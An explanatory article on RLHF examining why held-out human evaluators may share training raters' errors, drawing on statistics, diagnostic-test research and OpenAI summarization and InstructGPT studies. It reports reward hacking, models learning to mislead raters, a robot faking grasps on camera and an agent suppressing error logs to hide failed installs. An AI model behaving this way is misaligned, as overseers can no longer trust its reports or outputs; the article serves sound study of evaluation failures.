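# Shared Errors Between the People Whose Ratings Train AI Models and the People Who Evaluate Them

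## How the same kind of human judgment trains a model and then tests it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare answers, and training pushes the model toward answers like the ones they picked. Developers then usually have people evaluate the trained model too. *Training raters* are the people whose judgments supply the reward during training. *Held-out evaluators* are people who judge the trained model and whose ratings were not used to train it. Developers want these evaluators to catch whatever went wrong in training, but they can do so only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes as the training raters.

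### From comparisons to a trained model

The method became popular after *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people without special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some fairly complex behaviors. OpenAI later applied the method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, which are still standard.

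The developer begins by collecting comparisons. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is practical because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score, r. Under the usual assumption, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 points higher. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if raters regularly pick a wrong answer over a right one, the reward model fits their choices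 better by giving the wrong answer the higher score.

Finally, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so training maximizes the average of r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Without the penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's problems. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts, with no person rating the answers as the model produced them.

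At the end of training, the model gets a high score from a reward model that predicts human opinion, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the model is good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to go beyond this score and evaluate the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Developers could in principle check every answer against the truth instead, but for most of what people ask a chatbot, that would take experts with no time limit, and no developer can afford many of them.

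### Three scores for one answer

Liu and colleagues reprint a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied with only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions can change and it is good to check a recent source. The participant preferred the second reply.

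Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three scores for an answer like this. R* is its true quality, which is what the developer wants, here the right name. R^human is the rating a person with limited time gives it. R^train is the reward model's estimate of that rating, and training optimizes only R^train.

"Jacob Zuma" has low true quality whoever reads it, but its human rating depends on the reader. The PRISM participant rejected it, while someone who last followed South African politics in 2016 might have found it crisp and the other reply evasive. Its reward-model score depends on habits the reward model learned from thousands of other comparisons, and one of those habits counts against the hedged reply naming Ramaphosa. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put an expression of doubt ("I'm not entirely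 sure, but I think...") in front of answers and scored them with five reward models, some at or near the state of the art. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the doubt than with it. Their accuracy at picking correct answers over incorrect ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged, which is close to the choice between the Ramaphosa and Zuma replies.

Reward hacking means raising the training score without raising true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which the score rises while quality falls. According to the survey, high-scoring answers really are better early in training, so score and quality rise together. Optimization then reaches kinds of output that were rare in the comparisons, where the score depends mostly on surface features that used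 to accompany quality, such as an authoritative tone. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. A confident tone is easier to learn than South African politics, so if both raise the score, training will tend to produce the tone.

### Where the error gets in

The distance between what the developer wants and what training rewards splits into two parts. If the three scores share a scale, then

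true quality − predicted rating = (true quality − human rating) + (human rating − predicted rating).

People can misjudge an answer, or the reward model can mispredict people's judgments. Both errors can produce the same behavior, and it is impossible to tell from the behavior alone which one caused it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of reward models that favor long answers. Raters may have wanted informative answers, which tend to be long, and the reward model learned to favor length instead. Or raters may themselves prefer long answers, especially when they are tired, have stopped reading closely and fall back on "longer is better".

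There is good evidence that reward models mispredict people's preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The team also optimized a series of summarizers against one reward model, each more strongly than the last, and had labelers compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, ordinary labelers clearly saw the reward hacking, and their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two ran in opposite directions.

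*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same divergence in much more detail, but with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of the human labelers. Its curves show how far a trained reward model's scores can diverge from the gold-standard scores it learned to predict. They can't show the effect of errors in the gold-standard scores, because the experiment defines those scores as correct.

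Errors in people's judgments of answers are harder to demonstrate, because someone has to recognize the mistake. Sometimes anyone could see it from another camera angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had correctly predicted the evaluators' judgments, and a second group watching the same video would have approved too. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

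The bias against hedging looks like a similar case in text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the texts that human judges chose and rejected in preference datasets. The judges did not favor emphatic certainty, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the rejected texts. But they did mark down expressions of doubt, and the reward model in the study showed the same pattern. If that is right, a reward model that penalizes hedging is at least partly reproducing a real human preference, and new evaluators who share that preference will like the resulting model.

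The difference matters a good deal for safety. Wen and colleagues argue that a model that exploits only the reward model does limited harm, because people recognize the bad outputs and reject them. If the outputs also fool people, nobody rejects them. They add that training is less likely to produce outputs that fool people, because the model never receives R^human directly, so an exploit learned from R^train has to carry over to R^human.

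### What "held out" can mean

A developer needs new ratings to expose a reward model that mispredicts people, but those ratings don't strictly have to come from new people. The labelers in the summarization study belonged to the same workforce that had supplied the training comparisons, and they still noticed the decline. New evaluators help catch the other kind of error, where people misjudge the answer, but how they differ from the original raters matters a lot.

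The InstructGPT evaluation differed from training in several ways. Its test prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. For one check, OpenAI hired new labelers from the same vendors but didn't give them the screening test that the training labelers had passed. The instructions also changed, from prioritizing helpfulness to the user during training to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. "Held out" can refer to any of these differences, or to others that the evaluation didn't include.

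| What is new | Error it can remove | Error it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Good results that hold only for the questions used in training | Any misjudgment that carries over from one question to the next |
| Individuals from the same rater pool | One rater's quirks and slips | Habits that come from shared recruitment, instructions and pay |
| The rater pool | Habits of one workforce, such as its background or its customs on the job | Misjudgments common to most people |
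| Instructions | Judging by the wrong criterion | Faults that raters cannot see, whatever the criterion |
| Information | Faults invisible in the answer alone | Carelessness, or a wish to approve |
| Incentives | Skimming, guessing and other cut corners | Mistakes that a careful, motivated person also makes |

A rater pool here is a group of people whom a developer recruits, instructs and pays in the same way. The top two rows are cheap for developers, and the rest are expensive.

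Instructions to labelers can at least partly override a general human dislike of hedges, if there is one. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such overhedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. But instructions can also give labelers a shared bias, and evaluators who read the same guidelines will have it too.

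Hurried raters and uninformed raters approve the same wrong answers, so it is easy to confuse poor incentives with a lack of information. Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay evaluators per item, which rewards speed. Paying for accuracy should help with that, but it won't help much when the task is too hard. The same survey cites an experiment in which evaluators had unlimited time to find the critical errors in a model's summaries and still missed more than half. A bonus for accuracy might prompt a rater to look up the name "Jacob Zuma", if the rater is free to do so. To find a flaw deep in a long computer program, the rater may need test results or a second opinion.

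### Would a fresh group notice?

Casper and colleagues warn that "training and evaluation failures will be correlated" because developers generally can't check a reward model directly. Developers instead train a model with it and ask people about the outputs, so human approval is both the training signal and the test. The thesis is that when training raters and held-out evaluators share a misjudgment, RLHF moves the model toward the outputs that both groups get wrong. Approval from a fresh group is then weak evidence of improvement, and a larger group of the same sort is hardly better, because more ratings average out random errors but not shared ones.

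Considerable evidence supports the rival view, that people differ enough, and judge well enough, for a fresh group to be a useful check. Labelers often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among labelers and between labelers and researchers. People also seem to judge better than the models that imitate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on five features that are often mistaken for quality, including length, jargon and excessive agreement with the user. The models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Across the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disfavored them. If most reward hacking exploits features like these, nearly any attentive human should catch it.

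Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that standard training on paid annotators' judgments makes models mislead as much as Wen and colleagues reported. Their doubt rests on the design of that experiment, in which the reward model never saw the passage that the questions were about and the model under training usually saw only a fragment. In the one setting they reran, with the full passages restored and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so the rerun provides evidence on whether training leads models away from correct answers, but not on whether people would notice if it did.

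Disagreement among raters supports the rival less than it seems to, because people can disagree on a quarter of all comparisons, mostly close calls, and still all be fooled by a fluent wrong answer on a subject none of them knows. The thesis also doesn't require a large bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work showing that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew toward length in the preference data. However, amplification may also make a feature immediately obvious to a newcomer. That is probably true of excess length, but not of a wrong name in a confident sentence, because amplification makes such errors more common without changing how each one looks.

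## Why agreement between raters does not show that they are right

Suppose that a pool of raters slightly overrates assertive answers. Their ratings then follow

rating = true quality + b × assertiveness + individual error,

where b is the pool's bias, in rating points per unit of assertiveness. The middle term is a shared bias, because it moves everyone's ratings in the same direction. Individual error differs from rater to rater and averages out. Length, flattery or any other feature could take the place of assertiveness.

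Suppose that training lowers true quality by 0.3 and raises assertiveness by 2. The average rating then changes by −0.3 + 2b, where b is how much a pool of raters raises its ratings per unit of assertiveness. A pool with b = 0.25 reports a gain of 0.2, while a pool with b = 0.05 reports a loss of 0.2. Ratings rise only if b exceeds 0.15, the quality lost divided by the assertiveness gained. If raters compare the old and new models directly and choose according to the σ formula that reward models assume, the first pool prefers the new model 55% of the time and the second pool 45%. Unbiased raters would prefer it 43% of the time.

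Two pools of raters can have quite different biases and still agree that a model has improved. With biases of 0.2 and 0.4, they report gains of 0.1 and 0.5 for a model that has become worse. A developer who sees two positive results can't tell from the ratings whether the model improved or both biases are above 0.15.

Held-out evaluators can approve of the result even if they are less biased than the training raters. If the reward model predicts the training raters perfectly, training keeps increasing assertiveness as long as one more unit lowers quality by less than b. Suppose each unit lowers quality more than the last, so that reaching assertiveness a lowers it by ka² in total. Ignoring the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, training stops where the next unit would lower quality by exactly b, at a = b/(2k). The total loss is then ab/2, or b/2 per unit on average, so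 held-out evaluators approve of the result if they have more than half the bias of the training raters. The example above fits this case, with k = 0.075 and b = 0.3 for the training raters. The fraction would be different for other quality-loss curves.

Training often improves quality as well as assertiveness, and the same bias then inflates the measured gain. If quality rises by 0.2 and assertiveness by 1, a pool of raters with b = 0.25 reports a gain of 0.45, more than twice the real one. An inflated gain is probably more common than a reversed sign.

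### What more raters can fix

Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 independent ratings of each model, the pool with b = 0.25 reports a gain of 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.48. With 10,000 ratings of each, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.23. The true change is −0.3, which is outside both intervals, but the larger study looks much more conclusive.

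A standard formula shows how little a crowd adds when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each rater's total error on an answer has variance s², and that any two raters' errors have correlation r. The average of n ratings then has error variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent ratings has s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.3, 100 raters are worth about 3.3 independent ones. However many raters the developer adds, the number never exceeds 1/r.

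| Correlation between raters' errors | 10 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | 1,000 raters are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the general problem of combining estimates whose errors are related. It shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". The value of each additional source can also fall quickly.

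A low correlation between raters is less reassuring than the table suggests. In the rating model, r = b²v/(b²v + e²), where v is the variance of assertiveness from answer to answer and e² is the variance of individual error. With b = 0.25 and both variances equal to 1, r is only about 0.06, so the raters look almost independent even though their shared bias is large enough to reverse the verdict in the example. The correlation measures how errors vary across a set of answers, so it does not capture the roughly 0.5 points that training adds to every rating by making nearly all the answers more assertive. Testing more prompts would help if the shared error raised some ratings and lowered others, but it does not reduce a shift that is the same on every prompt.

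### Right-or-wrong verdicts

In many evaluations, raters judge whether an answer is right. When researchers know the correct answer, they can check whether two raters agree more often than their accuracy would explain.

Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let X₁ and X₂ be 1 when the first and second rater approve. Let p be the share of answers that are right. For each rater, let J be the approval rate on right answers minus the approval rate on wrong ones. Suppose that the raters err independently, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one rater's verdict carries no information about the other's. Then

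cov(X₁, X₂) = J₁J₂p(1 − p), and cov(Xᵢ, Y) = Jᵢp(1 − p).

Dividing by the standard deviations turns these covariances into correlations and gives a product rule:

corr(X₁, X₂) = corr(X₁, Y) × corr(X₂, Y).

For example, suppose that half the answers are right and that each rater judges right and wrong answers correctly 80% of the time. Each rater's verdicts then have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. If the raters make errors independently, their verdicts should have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, and they should agree on 68% of answers. If the correlation between their verdicts is instead 0.6, they agree on 80%. Neither rater is more accurate, but they now both approve 10% of the wrong answers, up from 4%. In the extreme case, they agree on everything and are wrong about the same fifth of the answers.

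Training experiments with known answers supply the correlations needed to apply the rule. If two raters are both wrong more often than the product of their error rates, the excess shows that they share errors, but it doesn't identify the cause. Both may like a confident tone, or some wrong answers may be hard to spot. The excess also doesn't distinguish between rejecting the same good answers and approving the same bad ones, since both raise it equally. If the answer key counts half-right answers as right, two excellent raters who both mark them down will show an excess without making a mistake.

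Raters can also be wrong as a group when their errors coincide no more often than chance predicts. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of approving any wrong answer, independently of the others. Their errors follow the product rule, but a majority of 101 such raters will approve a given wrong answer about 98% of the time. Independent repetition helps someone who knows the error rates. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a test for a rare disease, where one positive result means almost nothing but enough repetitions settle the diagnosis, as long as they are independent given the patient's true state. Similarly, if people approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the approval rate in a large enough group can distinguish the two. But a developer who doesn't know these rates may well take 60% approval as a good result.

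### Medical tests without a perfect reference

Medical researchers often have to judge a new test against an older one that also gives some wrong results, much as a developer judges the training raters' verdicts against those of held-out evaluators.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out how far the result is off. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test correctly calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it correctly calls negative. With slightly simplified notation, their formula is

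apparent sensitivity − true sensitivity = (c − (1 − p)(1 − s)J) / q.

In this formula, p is the share of people who have the disease, s is the reference test's specificity, and q is the share of people whom the reference test calls positive. J is the new test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, as in the product rule. The term c is the covariance between the two tests' results among people with the same true status, averaged over the sick and the healthy. If errors are independent, c is zero and the new test usually looks worse than it is, because the reference test's mistakes are counted against it. A positive c raises the new test's apparent accuracy.

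Both effects appear in the example of the two raters who are each right 80% of the time. If the second rater serves as the reference and their errors are independent, the first appears 68% accurate. With the excess correlation in the example, the two effects happen to cancel, and the first rater appears 80% accurate, which is correct. If the two make exactly the same mistakes, the first appears 100% accurate.

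The distortion can be large with realistic figures. Doctors usually check new typhoid tests against blood culture, which almost never gives a false positive but misses about half of cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) describe a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of cases. If its results correlate with those of blood culture at 0.4 among people who have typhoid, it appears to detect 96%, because blood culture also misses most of the cases that the new test misses, and those cases are not counted as errors.

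Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, suggests that people can share errors just as tests can, because clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same borderline patients. Torrance also reports Vacek's 1985 finding that estimated error rates can be too low when two observers' errors are dependent. Torrance simulated groups of three or four observers and estimated each observer's accuracy with a statistical method based on their pattern of agreement. The method usually overestimated the accuracy of observers who shared errors, and it underestimated the accuracy of an independent observer in the same group.

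That second result implies that if most raters share a misjudgment, screening raters by how often they agree with the group will tend to remove those who don't share it. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found a strong version of this effect. They simulated five tests on 500 people, with four similar blood tests and one independent culture test that almost never gave false positives. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, an analysis that assumed independent errors underestimated the culture test's specificity. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in only about 8% of simulations, compared with 97% for an analysis that allowed for the dependence. Presumably, when four tests missed an infection and the culture found it, the analysis often counted the culture as wrong.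 But treating the culture as a perfect reference gave even worse results, so a crude correction for imperfect evaluators may be better than none.

More data alone can't reveal how much error two groups share, as Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) show in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*. Of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, 25% tested positive for a parasite on a stool examination and 77% on a blood test. These figures are consistent with a perfect stool test and an infection rate of 25%, a perfect blood test and a rate of 77%, or everyone being infected. The infection rate and each test's sensitivity and specificity make five unknowns, before any shared error is considered. Two yes-or-no tests provide only three independent numbers, so even an infinite sample couldn't determine all five. Standard methods that allow for shared error need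 at least four tests, and Subtil and colleagues cite work in which different assumptions about the dependence between tests fitted the data equally well but gave different accuracies.

Agreement between two rater pools does not show that either is accurate. Testing their accuracy requires information from outside the pools, such as answers that experts have checked or errors that researchers planted.

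Shared error isn't always a serious problem in medicine. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring it generally causes little bias, even when something other than the disease has a moderate effect on both tests. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compared ways to detect a genetic variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Human raters' errors may sometimes be this independent too.

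### Selection makes a small shared weakness matter more

Nobody selects patients for their ability to fool a test, whereas RLHF selects AI answers for raters' approval.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but persuasive. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 90% of the persuasive wrong ones and 10% of the plainly wrong ones. In each round of training, the model learns to produce each kind of answer as often as it appeared among the approved answers. A new group with the same weakness for persuasive wrong answers then evaluates the model. The *false approval rate* is the share of wrong answers that these evaluators accept as right.

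| | Right answers | Answers the fresh group approves | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 66% | 30% |
| After one round | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 85% | 90% | 87% |

The model improves because training removes most of the plainly wrong answers. But it can't improve beyond 86%, because raters approve right answers and persuasive wrong ones equally often, so training never changes the ratio between them. Meanwhile, the evaluators catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors, though their judgment hasn't changed. If researchers had measured the false approval rate on the original model, they would have found 30% and might have considered the evaluators fairly reliable.

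Unlike this filter, real training also changes individual answers, and it may produce new kinds of persuasive error or make the old ones easier to recognize.

### Evaluators who see the same incomplete record

More careful raters might correct the biases described so far, but care helps much less when raters can't see the evidence they need to judge correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the AI system sees everything about its task and the human evaluator sees only part of it.

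In their model, the evaluator looks at a record, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the behavior by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each course of action looks to the evaluator, and training maximizes that.

Their main example is an agent that is supposed to install two pieces of software, Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics chip. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, add a command that suppresses errors, or skip CUDA. If a normal installation fails, the log shows an error message. A log with no mention of CUDA could mean that the agent skipped it, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

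Suppose skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden failure is worth −5. An evaluator who thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability h will value that log at −5h, which is better than a visible failure whenever h is below 0.8. A successful installation looks the same with or without the command that suppresses errors, so the agent loses nothing by always using it. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that training switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where their theory predicted.

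Their theorem generalizes the example. Call the average amount by which people overrate a system's behavior its overestimation error, and the average amount by which they underrate it its underestimation error. For any behavior,

how good it looks − how good it is = overestimation error − underestimation error.

If the behavior that is truly best and the behavior that looks best are each best on only one count, switching from the first to the second makes the system look better but actually makes it worse. The gap between how good it looks and how good it is must therefore grow. Either people overrate the system more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underrate it less, which they call overjustification when it comes at the expense of real value. The result requires that a given state of affairs always produces the same record, but not that the system intends to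 deceive.

General suspicion is an imperfect remedy because it can lead to overjustification. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a mathematics package for the programming language Python, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. If the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent did nothing, training favors long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

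Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator, but their argument also applies to a second group that sees the same kind of record. In the CUDA illustration, if training raters put h at 0.2, the silent log seems worth −1 to them. If held-out evaluators put h at 0.6, it seems worth −3. Both groups therefore prefer it to an honest error message worth −4, despite their different beliefs. Even a careful reader of the log may put h below 0.8, the point at which the two options would seem equally bad, whereas evaluators with access to the machine could check whether CUDA works.

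A developer might instead try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback is sometimes not enough to determine the evaluator's values. In the CUDA example, no comparison reveals how the evaluator values a success with suppressed errors relative to a normal success, because the two look identical. The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behavior in three, though the researchers think one of those three results was luck.

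### When a fresh group does catch the problem

All of this depends on the held-out evaluators having a large enough bias in the same direction as the training raters. In the original example, a pool with b = 0.05 still reports the decline in quality. But whether a bias is small enough to be harmless depends on how much quality falls with each unit of the feature that raters favor. If a unit of some other feature lowers quality by only 0.02, evaluators with b = 0.05 will report an improvement instead.

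Biases can also cancel between people. If half of a pool has b = 0.25 and the other half has b = −0.15, the average is 0.05 and the pool again reports a loss. Biases about different features cancel less reliably. Raters who like assertiveness and dislike length may score an answer with too much of both fairly accurately, but training can make answers more assertive and shorter, so that both biases favor the model. The linear model may also be inaccurate at the extremes, because people who enjoy a little flattery can find a lot of it off-putting.

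Missing information does no harm when the behavior that looks best is also the best. Lang and colleagues mention another exception, which they consider unrealistic. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would rate it correctly on average, even without seeing any record.

Finally, the error may lie only in the reward model. Suppose it learns a bias of b + d, where b is the training raters' bias and d is its error in predicting their ratings. Training responds to b + d, while new evaluators from the same pool respond only to b. If b = 0.05 and d = 0.2, training has the same incentive as if raters had a bias of 0.25, but raters from that pool, whose bias is only 0.05, would report a loss of 0.2 on the resulting model. This would explain why labelers noticed the heavy reward hacking in the summarization experiment.

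## Checks with labelers who took no part in training

Much of today's practice for human evaluation of RLHF models goes back to three OpenAI studies from 2019 to 2022. In the first, the same workforce trained and judged the model, and the researchers distrusted the result. By the third, OpenAI was hiring a separate group of labelers as a check.

### A summarizer that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. Each of the main summarizers learned from 60,000 of these choices. For the final evaluation, three Scale labelers compared summaries of each of 1,024 new texts, following the same instructions as in training, and the majority vote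 decided the winner.

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying, and when they looked at the summaries, they saw that most of the text was copied from the source. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It copied selectively, starting about 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". Even so, on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles, labelers preferred the output of a program that simply copies the first three sentences of any text.

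Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. Labelers have to read the source closely to check a paraphrase, but they can verify a copied sentence in a moment. The team suspects some labelers checked mainly for copying because it was quicker. Collecting labels while the model trained made quality control harder, and the team didn't notice the habit in time.

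Copying does keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves. The copying model made only statements that the source supported in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained on human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. A labeler who cared most about accuracy therefore had a good reason to prefer the copying model, even without relying on a shortcut. But as Ziegler and colleagues point out, this doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries.

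The researchers call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those labelers' judgments, but not that the judgments match what the developer wants. New labelers from Scale might not have helped much. Scale tested its freelancers on questions where several trusted labelers had agreed, and it removed those who did badly. If the trusted labelers favored copying, Scale would have tended to remove people who didn't. The researchers found the problem by counting copied sentences and by adding a baseline so simple that its success was suspicious.

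The rates of agreement are also consistent with researchers and labelers having different standards. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%, where guessing would give 25%. (These figures come from the appendix of Ziegler and colleagues; their main text gives 46% for researchers and labelers.) However, the 38% has a margin of 5 points either way, and on another task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more often than with each other.

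### Closer work with labelers

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried to get labelers to reward what the researchers wanted. They paid labelers by the hour, so that rushing earned nothing extra. During a paid training period, labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, tracked how often each labeler agreed with them, and fired the weakest performers.

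Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Guessing would give 50%. Most labelers were therefore unlikely to be using a shortcut of their own, as they may have done in 2019. But the researchers had partly taught labelers to agree with them, so the agreement rate can't be used to detect a misjudgment they passed on. This is probably a minor worry for short Reddit posts, since anyone can reread the post and check.

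The preference for copying largely disappeared on Reddit posts. In 2019, labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly in the human evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues print three examples in which a post's first two sentences, used as its summary, scored 3, 1 and 2 out of 7 for overall quality. The comparison is imperfect because they had also filtered out some of the worst human-written summaries. Still, it suggests that the earlier preference came largely from how those labelers worked, and that a developer can change such habits without recruiting a different kind of person.

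On news articles, labelers still preferred the first three sentences, rating them 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. This time the researchers checked whether that preference was justified. In 20 of 143 sampled comparisons, labelers had rated the copied opening at least 3 points higher. In 13 of those 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were actually "highlights" from news sites, often meant for people who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments were mostly reasonable. Some of what looked like a labeling shortcut in 2019 was therefore probably a mistake by the researchers, who had assumed that the human-written summaries were good.

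The team also corrected for a bias toward length that labelers might share. Its models wrote longer summaries than people did, and labelers may prefer longer summaries for a good reason, such as fuller coverage of the post, or for a bad one. A statistical adjustment for length lowered the models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. This kind of correction works only for a bias that researchers already suspect and can measure.

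### A failure that labelers caught

The same study includes the over-optimization test from the first section, in which labelers' preferences fell while the reward model predicted that they would rise. Stiennon and colleagues print some of the heavily optimized summaries. In one example, the human-written summary said that a 28-year-old man in San Jose wanted to learn gymnastics. The heavily optimized model described a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Many of its other summaries followed the same template, including the misspellings and the closing plea for help.

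Human evaluation clearly succeeded here. The labelers' preferences also showed roughly how much optimization was too much, which the reward model's score did not.

The model that produced the gymnastics summary had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the larger of the two final models. At 14, the summaries read normally, so any remaining errors would be less obvious, such as a wrong detail in a fluent sentence. Labelers who could see the post could often catch those too, but the test with garbled text doesn't measure how often they did.

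### New labelers for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had held-out labelers, the unscreened group from the same vendors (Upwork and Scale AI), evaluate InstructGPT. These labelers preferred it to GPT-3, the model it started from, at about the same rate as the training labelers did. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. The researchers concluded that InstructGPT wasn't simply overfitting to the preferences of the training labelers.

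A second experiment tested the reward model in the same way. The researchers split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate for the unseen group, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose choices they were trained on. Two training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted an unseen labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice would have.

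Both results are good evidence against one kind of failure, in which training mainly exploits the quirks of a few contractors. If that had happened, the new labelers would have liked InstructGPT noticeably less, and accuracy on the unseen group would have dropped much closer to 50%. This was a real possibility because there were only about 40 contractors and most comparisons had only one labeler each.

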